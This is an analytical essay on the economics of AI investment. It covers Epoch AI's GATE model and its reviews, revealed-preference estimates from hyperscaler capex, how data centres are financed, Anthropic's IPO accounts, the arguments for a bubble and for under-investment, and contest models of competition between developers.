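Spending on hardware raises effective compute by adding to the stock of chips, about 30% of which wears out each year. Research improves hardware and algorithms, but with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a research budget raises the rate of progress by only about 10%. Better algorithms make every installed chip more useful, while better hardware designs help only when the planner buys new chips.

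Rapid expansion is expensive. The paper sets out the cost of new compute in a formula that, expressed as a multiple of the ordinary price, becomes

> price multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

where x is the amount bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is an adjustment time of two years and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Buying a tenth of the existing stock costs 1.3 times the ordinary price. Buying half of it costs 3.75 times as much per chip, and buying as many chips as already exist costs ten times as much. At still higher rates, a sixteenfold increase in spending only about doubles the number of chips obtained. Conventional capital is much easier to expand; adding a tenth of the existing stock in a year costs just 5% extra.

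**From compute to automated tasks.** GATE arranges all work on a line from the easiest task to automate to the hardest. How far along the line AI can go depends on the effective compute in the largest training run. Extra inference can stretch a model further, but in the default settings a hundredfold increase in inference is worth only a tenfold increase in training, and the most that inference can contribute is equivalent to about 300 times more training. The share of tasks that AI can do is 10% until this combined measure, C, reaches a threshold, C₀, of about 10^30.5 operations. Then it rises with the logarithm of C:

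> share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log C₁ − log C₀)

AI can do every task once C reaches C₁, which is 10^36.5. This figure comes from Cotra's estimates and is extremely uncertain, ranging from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. With the default values, training runs have to grow about 200-fold from the largest of early 2025 before AI can do any new tasks, and about 200-million-fold before it can do them all. Between those points, each tenfold increase lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks.

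This function lets us estimate how much a developer would choose to spend on a run, rather than how much it could afford. Spending 1% more on a run automates about another 0.065% of work. If the developer captures 5% of the value and the model stays useful for one year, that extra automation earns the developer $1.6 billion. The extra spending is profitable as long as it is less than that, so the developer would stop at a run of about $160 billion, or 0.14% of GWP, even if the finished model earned $1.25 trillion. For a run costing 1% of GWP to be the most profitable, the developer would have to capture about 37% of the value or use the model for about seven years. The estimate could be too low, because a larger model may also need less inference for hard tasks, and because a developer with a smaller model might lose its customers to a rival.

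In GATE, the number of "digital workers" on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to replace one person. That requirement rises a billionfold from the easiest task to the hardest. At the hardware price GATE assumes for 2025, and with a model large enough for the task, replacing one worker takes about $30 of chips for a task halfway between the easiest and the hardest, and about $1 million for the hardest. World pay averages roughly $14,000 per worker, so running costs would hardly matter for the easier half of all work, but they would make AI more expensive than people for roughly the hardest 15% to 20% of tasks until chips or algorithms improved. A single rate of value capture, such as the 5% above, doesn't account for this variation.

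**From tasks to output.** The planner combines all labour tasks, by humans and machines, into one total, T, and combines that with conventional capital, K, to produce output, Y:

> Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35
>
> T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

A is a constant for general technology and Tᵢ is the amount of work done on task i. The parameter ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. A value of 1 would make tasks interchangeable, and a very large negative value would make output depend entirely on the scarcest one. The default of −0.65 gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. This makes tasks complements, so a large supply of one raises the value of the others. Work that AI cannot do then holds back the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect or a bottleneck.

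The table shows how high output could rise, as a multiple of its level without automation, if there were unlimited digital workers for the automated tasks and conventional capital grew in step with output.

| Share of tasks automated | Default (ρ = −0.65) | Default, but displaced workers cannot change tasks | Stronger bottlenecks (ρ = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
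| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 59 | 12 | 6.9 |

If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, this formula gives Davidson's estimate that automating 20% of work would raise output by 25%. With GATE's default value of ρ, it gives 76%. This parameter is important but has weak empirical support. Epoch AI set the default by averaging the values of ρ at the two ends of a published range for the economy-wide elasticity of substitution, 0.45 to 0.87.

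The formula also shows why GATE justifies so much more spending than the break-even calculation. At today's pay, 1% of the world's work is worth $0.5 trillion a year. In GATE, when AI already does half of all tasks, automating another 1% can raise output by about 5%, which would be $6 trillion even at today's GWP. About three fifths of this gain comes from shrinking the set of tasks that limit output. The rest comes from freeing people who can then work on the remaining tasks.

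But prices may fall as automation spreads. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who all contributed to GATE, argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. A customer will not pay more for a machine than for a person who can do the same job, so lower wages would limit what developers can charge for each task. GATE does not calculate prices, but its production function implies that in competitive markets 65% of output pays for labour tasks, whether people or machines perform them. Total payments for these tasks would therefore grow with the economy even as the price of each task fell, and more of them would go to the owners of chips.

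Consumption plus the four kinds of investment cannot exceed output. When output grows, the planner can therefore invest more without cutting consumption, and that investment automates more tasks. Epoch AI's software solves for all years at once, typically 80, by adjusting the planner's yearly choices until no further change improves the objective. The planner can therefore spend heavily in the first year for benefits that arrive much later.

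### What GATE recommends

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the March post announcing the model, reported that on the default settings the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. In June, Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The technical paper puts gross saving worldwide at around 27% of world output, so the planner would either put nearly all of the world's normal saving into AI or cut consumption sharply.

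Potlogea and Ho found that growth picks up well before full automation. It can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50% to 70%. The first result is less surprising given the table above, since automating 30% of tasks can eventually multiply output by 2.5, and an economy that made this change in five years would grow by 20% a year. These shares of tasks refer to what AI can do, which may be well ahead of what employers have it do.

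GATE includes three optional add-ons that make the planner more cautious or the economy less flexible:

- The research wedge makes the planner underestimate what AI research achieves. It stands for benefits that spill over to competitors and the public, which a private investor would ignore.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner several theories of how much work AI will eventually be able to do. Evidence eliminates the wrong ones as automation advances.
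- Labour frictions prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

With the first two switched on, the best investment for 2025 falls from 24% of GWP to about 15%. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, comparable to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the last century. Growth exceeds 30% a year around the point of full automation.

The default path has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely". They built the add-ons to look for forces that might slow that growth. According to the announcement, one cause of the unrealistic figures is that GATE lets software replace people in every task, including physical ones, whereas many jobs would also need robots or other equipment. The near-term growth also depends on investment that has not happened. The five large technology companies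 spent $381 billion in 2025, one sixty-fifth of what the planner would have spent.

The model also leaves out things that would speed up growth. It holds general technology constant, so AI doesn't advance medicine, materials or any other field of research outside computing. Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the results depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that errors in the optimisation can distort them. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, gave their own forecast, expecting economic growth to reach 10% a year by 2035. Jones and Tonetti (2026) are more cautious, arguing in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the tasks machines do badly will restrain any growth explosion.

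### Why actual spending is so much lower

If $25 trillion is close to the right amount, it is odd that investors spend so little. Potlogea and Ho list several explanations but say they cannot tell which is the main one.

They first considered low value capture. A company that receives only a small part of the benefit from its investment will invest less than the planner. When they tested this with a research wedge of 10, initial investment barely changed, so they concluded that low value capture is not the full explanation.

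The test is too narrow to support that conclusion. The wedge affects only hardware and software research, so the planner still receives the full benefit of buying chips and training models. Even within research, a wedge of 10 makes the planner treat each budget as a tenth of its true size, but this lowers the expected rate of progress by only 28% because returns diminish so steeply in GATE. By contrast, a developer with 5% capture loses 95% of the benefit of everything it pays for. The earlier example, in which the world would pay up to $31 trillion for an earlier date and a developer $0.6 trillion, suggests that low capture and private discount rates could account for most of the gap. It does not establish this, because it gives an upper limit for one benefit, while the $25 trillion comes from a full optimisation.

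Uncertainty about how far automation could go made more difference. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and an even chance that it could reach 100%. These beliefs are still optimistic, because even in the worse case output could eventually rise to two and a half times its present level. The planner also knew how much compute each step requires, although the paper's own range for full automation spans eight orders of magnitude. An investor who thinks AI may never do much more than it does today, or who gives full automation a one-in-twenty chance, would spend considerably less than 15% of GWP. Nobody has published GATE results for such beliefs, so the simulations do not show how much doubt about AI's abilities could explain the gap.

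The remaining explanations have not had a test in the model:

- Investors may expect regulation that slows adoption, or taxes on unusually high profits. Either would work like lower value capture. A developer that expected to lose half its profits to a new tax would break even at half the spending.
- They may doubt that AI can do physical work at a reasonable cost. The paper itself treats the difference between manual and cognitive tasks as one of its more important omissions.
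- They may be making a mistake. Potlogea and Ho mention a dislike of bets whose odds nobody knows, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, and conformism.

They also accept that GATE could be wrong in some way that investors can see. It may, for example, be wrong about the supply of chips. GATE lets the planner buy almost any quantity within a year at a high enough price, and much of the $25 trillion could go on paying extra for speed. Real factories cannot multiply their output in a few months at any price. Epoch AI sets the parameters for these adjustment costs by judgement, using an exponent of 2 for conventional capital and a higher exponent of 4 for compute because chip production is harder to expand. The paper lists chip manufacturing and electricity among the limits that its adjustment costs may not fully represent.

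Another is the planner's ability to coordinate. No company or government controls a quarter of world output. A developer that spent more than it could recover would go bankrupt, even if the world gained from the spending. A company also cannot borrow freely against profits it expects decades from now.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that their results should shift opinion "at least somewhat" towards the view that the world invests too little in AI, subject to the harm that AI development might do. This is a reasonable use of the model if the question is what would be best for the world. The results give much less reason to think that investors are missing profitable opportunities. With a capture rate of 5%, spending could be about right for investors even if it is far too low for the world.

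### The published reviews

Epoch AI also published two outside reviews of GATE. In one, the economist Ben Golub called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He particularly liked its distinction between software improvements, which benefit every chip, and hardware improvements, which benefit only new ones.

Golub's main reservation was that GATE keeps ρ constant, whereas he expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. A system that does routine work for an experienced professional makes that person more valuable, but a later version might replace or supervise them. He thought many of the model's qualitative results could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy. He also asked for more discussion of new kinds of work that people might take up as old ones disappear.

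Potlogea and Ho list both issues among their paper's limitations, and add that growth usually still accelerates under much stricter bottlenecks. That addresses the concern that −0.65 is too generous, but not Golub's concern, because they tested different constant values rather than a value that changes.

Golub's comments on investment matter more for the size of training budgets. He said the planner's choice would match the market's only if markets were complete and developers could charge for the benefits of their research. He suggested adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions, which economists can easily include. Such distortions need not reduce spending. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may overinvest in the hope of securing a monopoly. Developers also ignore the risks they impose on others, such as biological weapons or loss of control, so Golub did not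 accept that the world necessarily does too little AI research.

The paper defends using a planner on the grounds that any particular market structure would be an arbitrary choice, and it leaves alternatives to later work. This is fair for a first version, but it means that we cannot use GATE to tell whether competition would push spending above or below the planner's level.

Golub also questioned how GATE relates training to inference. In GATE, an AI whose training run was ten times too small for a task needs a hundred times as much inference to do it, which gives the planner a strong reason to train larger models. Golub observed that the largest models generally cost the most per token, the small unit of text that developers use for billing. A larger model could still be cheaper for a whole task if it needs fewer attempts, and he asked Epoch AI to explain this. If larger models save less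 than GATE assumes, the case for very large training runs is weaker.

The other reviewer, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raised objections in the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" about how AI could speed up research and the construction of chip factories, which he considered equivalent to ignoring AI that outperforms people. When he ran the most aggressive preset, which uses 95th-percentile values, AI progress was still much slower than in his median forecast.

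Potlogea and Ho largely concede the point about research. They say that a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without much more hardware or economic growth, cannot happen in GATE, where algorithms could improve several hundredfold in a year only if the economy grew by something like 1,000%. This is because GATE measures research by the money spent on it. With its default returns, making software progress ten times faster would take about 14 million times the initial research budget of $5 billion, or some 600 years of GWP. If an AI system could do the work of a research team for a few dollars, progress would no longer depend on spending in this way.

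They find it somewhat reassuring that critics attack the model from both sides. But the two sets of errors need not cancel out, because they affect different results. If Greenblatt is right, a given budget buys faster progress than GATE projects. If developers capture little of the value, the budget itself is smaller, however fast research goes.

Greenblatt also noted that GATE has no compute for experiments. Its planner puts all compute into either one ever-growing training run or digital workers, whereas Greenblatt believed that developers used more compute on research than on either training or useful inference. If AI investment did reach 24% of GWP, but the leading developer held only an eighth of all compute and put a twentieth of that into its final run, as in the earlier example, the run would cost 0.15% of GWP.

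## What today's investment implies about the returns firms expect

Companies seldom publish the return they expect from AI, but their investment gives some indication of it. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people believe from what they choose. Wachter and Wachter apply this method to the five technology companies in their capital spending data. If these companies don't expect to lose money, their spending shows how large a productivity gain they must expect.

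### From capex to productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output, Y, depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

> Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A firm keeps buying capital until another dollar's worth would earn only enough to cover wear and the return its investors require. Under this formula, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity, z, so a firm that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital. The growth of the capital stock therefore equals the growth in productivity, whatever the required return is, as long as that return stays constant.

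The calculation has three steps:

1. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, and 25% of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of capital.
2. Their capex for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose productivity rose by a factor m just before 2024. The firms bought all the extra capital they wanted in the first year, then replaced a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

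> 2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

The solution is m ≈ 2.7, which means the firms want about $1,670 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a real return of 15% a year. Adding 25% for wear, the capital has to earn 40% of its value each year, or about $670 billion, compared with $250 billion before the boom. If the required return is between 10% and 25%, the firms need $580 billion to $830 billion a year. By Moody's count, all their businesses and CoreWeave together generated $644 billion of cash in a year, which is within that range.

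The estimate of required earnings is more reliable than the productivity factor, because a company that pays more for memory chips must earn that money back even if it gets no more computing power. Wachter and Wachter do not adjust the dollar amounts for inflation, since general inflation would total only 8% to 12% over the period. Memory prices have risen much faster than that, so part of the factor of 2.7 probably reflects more expensive hardware.

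Other assumptions also change the factor. Wachter and Wachter calculated the 2.2 in the table below, and the other alternatives apply their formulas to different inputs.

| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 |
| Firms add capital year by year instead of all at once | 3.5 |
| Half of 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI, and that half stayed constant | 4.4 |
| 15% of capital wears out each year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
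| Firms were already investing for a 50% chance of another equal gain | 1.9 |
| Capex in 2027 is the same as in 2026 | 2.4 |
| The calculation stops at 2026 | 2.0 |

The 50% chance of another gain matters most for interpreting the result. Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms are responding to a gain that has already happened and expect no more before 2028, which they admit is unrealistic. Executives who talk about AI doing most office work within a few years are presumably building for future models as well as present ones. In that case, the investment reflects what executives hope AI will do more than what it can do now.

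### Three scenarios for 2030

To allow for further progress, Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity has a 50% chance of rising by another factor of 2.7 in 2029, and again in 2030. They call each rise a "boom" and the three possible outcomes moderate, transformative and singularity.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly capex afterwards |
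|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP figures are total gains since before the boom, on top of ordinary growth. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Even the lowest of the GDP figures is far above that estimate.

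In the moderate scenario, capex falls well below its 2026 level, because firms that have built all the capital they want only need to replace it. The three capex figures are about 0.4%, 1% and 2.7% of today's GWP. In the first case, these firms could not fund a training run at 1% of GWP. The run would take all of their yearly investment in the second case and more than a third of it in the last.

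The investment data do not determine these probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because uncertainty about whether a boom occurs is greatest at that value. The average GDP gain across the three scenarios is 26%, but it would be 14% with a 25% chance of a boom each year.

For the years after 2030 they use a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold increase, which they infer from the stock market. Companies in the S&P 500 pay dividends of about 1.06% of their share price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by roughly 7% a year, and a 4% chance of a 2.7-fold increase produces that growth on average. This method is rough because it applies the expected growth of the whole stock market to the AI sector and leaves out the cash that companies return by buying back shares.

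The GDP gains also depend on the exponent of 1/3 on capital, a standard value for the whole economy. This exponent implies that owners of capital receive a third of the AI sector's output, so earnings of $670 billion require output of about $2 trillion. AI is probably more capital-intensive than the economy as a whole. If capital received two thirds of the sector's output, the same earnings would require only about $1 trillion of output, and the GDP gain in the moderate scenario would be about half as large. The calculation is therefore better evidence of the profits firms need than of future GDP growth.

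### Mistakes and rivalry

Managers can be wrong about the gains they expect. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid much more optical fibre than their customers turned out to need. The same calculation, applied to their investment in 1999, would have shown that they expected productivity to rise a lot. Wachter and Wachter accept this objection. If AI turned out to be less useful than managers think, customers would not pay for more of it, and some of the companies that built data centres could go bankrupt.

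Rivalry is a separate problem because if several companies each invest as though they will win the whole market, their total investment exceeds what the market can repay. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

These results show that no single firm accounts for the whole effect, but they do little to answer the objection. The factor of 2.7 is the average of the five firms' factors, weighted by initial capital, so the separate factors had to lie around it. The separate factors cannot show whether the five firms' expectations can all come true. If each firm thought it had a 40% chance of winning the whole market, their chances would add up to 200%, and the market would need to be only half as large as their combined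 investment suggests.

The 2027 figures are also uncertain because they are estimates rather than company guidance. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's $285 billion partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and by Anthropic to secure up to 5 gigawatts. The estimate of what Amazon believes therefore depends on two customers that need to keep growing to pay for what they have ordered. Wachter and Wachter estimate $255 billion for Alphabet. One investor quoted in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) thought a figure of $300 billion could scare the market.

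Firms' spending could also understate the gain they expect. Managers may dislike risk or extra effort, and a company with a monopoly may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, could pay for their data centres from the profits of advertising, software and online shopping. By May 2026, capital expenditure (capex) was consuming most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. The broker CSC Financial reports that in the third quarter the cash capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was 108% higher than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow grew only about 10% (中金在线, *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS*, 2026).

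In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, spending $5.9 billion more than it took in. The gap grew to $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when capex reached a record $51.4 billion (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by selling shares, much more than it needed to fill the gap (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the third quarter of 2027.

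Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of over five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Much of their AI equipment will need replacing before they repay these bonds.

Other investors are paying for a growing part of the construction. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that meeting hyperscalers' computing needs will take about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. About 60% of the total would be equity and 40% debt, including $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds.

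His example is Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will cost about $30 billion and provide 2 gigawatts of capacity. Meta sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the building from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the building then sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta must pay the difference.

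Lenders charged 6.58% for this debt, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that this adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, which helps protect its credit rating and share price. He cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have made $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

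Outside financing complicates the revealed-preference calculation. Capex leaves out many of these commitments, so the companies may have more at stake in AI than the $2,452 billion suggests. However, a company can reasonably pursue less promising projects when lenders would bear part of the loss from failure. Meta's guarantee leaves most of the risk with Meta in this case, but other contracts may divide it differently. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the structures make it hard to tell who would bear the losses.

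### What the developers earn and spend

These investors ultimately depend on what customers pay for AI. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, gives the clearest view so far of a frontier developer's accounts. The figures in the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

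| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. Anthropic recorded the charge because investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and these notes became more valuable as the company did.

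Third-quarter revenue is less certain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of $16.8 billion, but this comes from Bloomberg, not the prospectus. If it is right, revenue grew by about 45% that quarter, after growing by nearly 150% the quarter before. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on compute than it does now. Estimates of the total range from $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) to up to $807 billion over the coming decade in the *New York Times*. The higher figure includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Spread evenly over the decade, $807 billion is about $80 billion a year. If compute continued to take 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need nearly $150 billion in revenue a year, a little over twice its reported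 third-quarter rate.

OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, so investors have no prospectus showing its revenue or costs. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, it spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The $50 billion planned for 2026 is better sourced, because it comes from Brockman's testimony. To keep that spending at 55% of revenue, OpenAI would need to earn about $90 billion this year.

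Press reports of compute spending have been accurate in at least one case. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic was spending about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Anthropic's prospectus later showed $8.95 billion for the two quarters together.

### The case for a bubble

Today's investment could be a bubble even if AI proves very useful. The capital has to earn about $670 billion a year, and soon, because a quarter of it wears out each year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year, some of which pays for staff and other costs. Cloud services, advertising and other developers will supply much of the rest, but the AI industry still has to find several hundred billion dollars of new earnings within a few years.

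The companies' finances are also closely connected. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. When a developer pays for compute with money raised from investors, the cloud company records ordinary revenue and may build another data centre to meet the demand. A developer that could no longer raise money would cut its orders, and cloud companies might then move work out of rented buildings into their own. The owners of those rented buildings often have only one tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt typically covers 70% to 80% of the cost of such buildings and their power supply, so a moderate fall in the buildings' value could wipe out the owners' stake.

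Share prices suggest that investors see more risk in data centres than they used to. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in property companies that own data centres used to move about half as much as the stock market, but now move about as much as the market. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), the BIS judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far above what debt prices implied.

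A collapse would also affect the wider economy, although economists disagree about how much growth now depends on AI investment. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment. Wachter and Wachter, citing the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, attribute to it about a fifth of growth over the year ending that quarter. They warn that if the productivity gain fails to appear, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

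### The case for under-investment

Customers are buying more AI even as suppliers struggle to deliver it. The typical Anthropic customer of a year ago now spends about nine times as much, after allowing for those who left or cut back. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. It has $561 billion of orders and expects to turn more than 55% of them into revenue within two years, an average of at least $150 billion a year, compared with a current annual rate of about $120 billion. In the telecoms boom, by contrast, companies built far ahead of demand.

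Shareholders' reactions may also lead executives to invest less than the expected returns justify. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% after its October results, despite the growth of its cloud business, because investors disliked the cost of expansion and the slowdown in search advertising. Microsoft's shares rose by more than 5%, and it still had positive free cash flow.

The possibility of further progress strengthens the argument. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another boom raises the capital firms want from $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion before anyone knows whether the boom will happen. A company that waits for certainty will have too few chips if the boom comes. Society could gain even more than firms, which is one reason GATE's planner would spend about $25 trillion a year.

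An investment boom may still have been worthwhile even if much of what it built was later abandoned. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Their owners abandoned about 63% of that track, but mostly decades later, after cars and motorways had taken their traffic. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, although railways were only one of the causes.

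### Weighing the two cases

Both cases can be true, because investors can lose money on something that benefits everyone else. Revenue figures for 2026 make it hard to argue that customers won't pay for AI at all, but they don't show that revenue will grow fast enough to cover the cost of equipment that lasts four years. Orders from developers are weak evidence that it will, because developers may have overestimated demand.

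In the summer, PREA Quarterly (2026), a property-investment magazine, followed up with an analyst who had warned six months earlier that data-centre companies would have to refinance too much debt at once. He thought bond sales had since reduced this risk, but he still worried about the industry's dependence on a few companies and about long-term debts that might outlast the assets behind them.

A fall in investors' confidence would affect training runs at today's scale much less than the far larger ones in long-term forecasts. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, about fifty times the $2.5 billion estimated earlier for a leading developer's final run in 2026. It could keep training models at that scale for some time even if nobody would lend to it, although it would also have to meet its compute commitments. A run at 1% of GWP would cost about $1.2 trillion, nine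 times what Anthropic holds, and any developer would need much higher revenue or continued support from investors to pay for it.

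## How competition changes the amount spent

The break-even calculation leaves out competitors, but they affect how much a developer can expect to earn from a model. If the company with the best model wins most of the market, each company has a reason to outspend the others. But if competitors can soon sell a similar model for less, winning the market is worth less, which makes an expensive training run harder to justify.

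### A contest for a fixed prize

*Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) models an industry in which each firm pays for research that lowers its own production costs. When more firms share the market, each does less research because it has fewer sales to spread the cost over, but the industry as a whole does more, as long as the firms can still cover their costs. Much of that research is duplication, so production costs end up higher than if a few firms had each done more.

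A simple contest gives the same pattern. Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total outlay. Call one firm's outlay x and the total X. An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x) ÷ X², so the firm keeps spending until V times that amount has fallen to one. With equal firms, X is n times x, which gives

> outlay of each firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²
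>
> total outlay = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

The table's dollar column assumes a prize of $1.25 trillion, which is one year's earnings for a model that does half of all paid work and captures 5% of the value of that work. The last column gives the prize at which each firm would spend $1.2 trillion, about 1% of GWP.

| Firms | Outlay of each | Total outlay | Outlay of each if V is $1.25 trillion | Prize needed for $1.2 trillion each |
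|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | $313 billion | $4.8 trillion |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V | $234 billion | $6.4 trillion |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.9V | $113 billion | $13.3 trillion |

Going from two firms to ten raises total spending by 80% but cuts each firm's spending by nearly two thirds, so the largest training run is smaller. If, as before, a tenth of each firm's spending goes to its final run, two firms competing for $1.25 trillion would each spend about $31 billion on that run.

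The formula gives zero spending when there is only one firm, because that firm has no rivals to beat. A real monopolist would still train models, since a better model earns more, but the formula includes only the spending that rivalry causes.

### Changing the assumptions

The contest assumes equal firms, a single winner and a prize that stays the same however many firms compete. It also assumes that doubling a firm's spending doubles its odds against each rival. If doubling spending quadrupled the odds, two firms would each spend half of V, so their combined spending would equal the value of the prize. If it raised the odds by only 41%, each would spend an eighth of V. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI developers. Larger runs bring diminishing improvements, but many customers may switch to a model that is only slightly better.

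AI also currently has more than one winner, since several developers earn billions of dollars from competing models. If half the prize were split equally among the firms regardless of what they spent, they would compete only for the other half, and each would spend half as much.

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* describes a market in which the number of firms does not affect research spending. Firms choose how many research projects to run and how much effort to put into each. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. An extra project therefore pays only if every other project fails, and the chance of that depends on how many projects there are, regardless of who owns them. Adding firms changes neither the number of projects nor the effort put into each, so new competitors would not shrink the largest run.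 The AI market lies somewhere between this model and the contest, because developers of similar AI models compete on price but still earn revenue.

The result changes more if a lead compounds. Suppose the developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, so that whoever wins this year also wins the following four years without further effort. At a 15% required return, the prize is then worth 3.9 times one year's earnings, V. Two equal firms would each spend 0.96V in the first year, which is $1.2 trillion if V is $1.25 trillion. Rivalry could therefore push one developer's spending to 1% of GWP, even though a year's earnings from winning are only about that much.

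Spending would fall once one firm was clearly ahead. If each dollar the leader spent did as much as ten dollars of its rival's spending, each firm would spend only 0.08V, because the rival would be unlikely to win and the leader could spend little and still probably win. When an advantage compounds, firms therefore spend earlier, before any of them has secured it.

There is some evidence that leads have begun to compound. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He can see this inside his own company, but he describes it as happening across the industry. If every leading developer speeds up together, none gains a lasting lead. OpenAI's larger stock of chips has not stopped Anthropic from catching up in revenue and funding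 either. An OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with OpenAI's 1.9.

### Imitation and falling prices

A developer can charge a high price only for work that cheaper models can't do. Some of the strongest competition comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as "not too far behind in quality". Such estimates rest largely on test scores, and a model can match another's score without being as reliable in everyday work.

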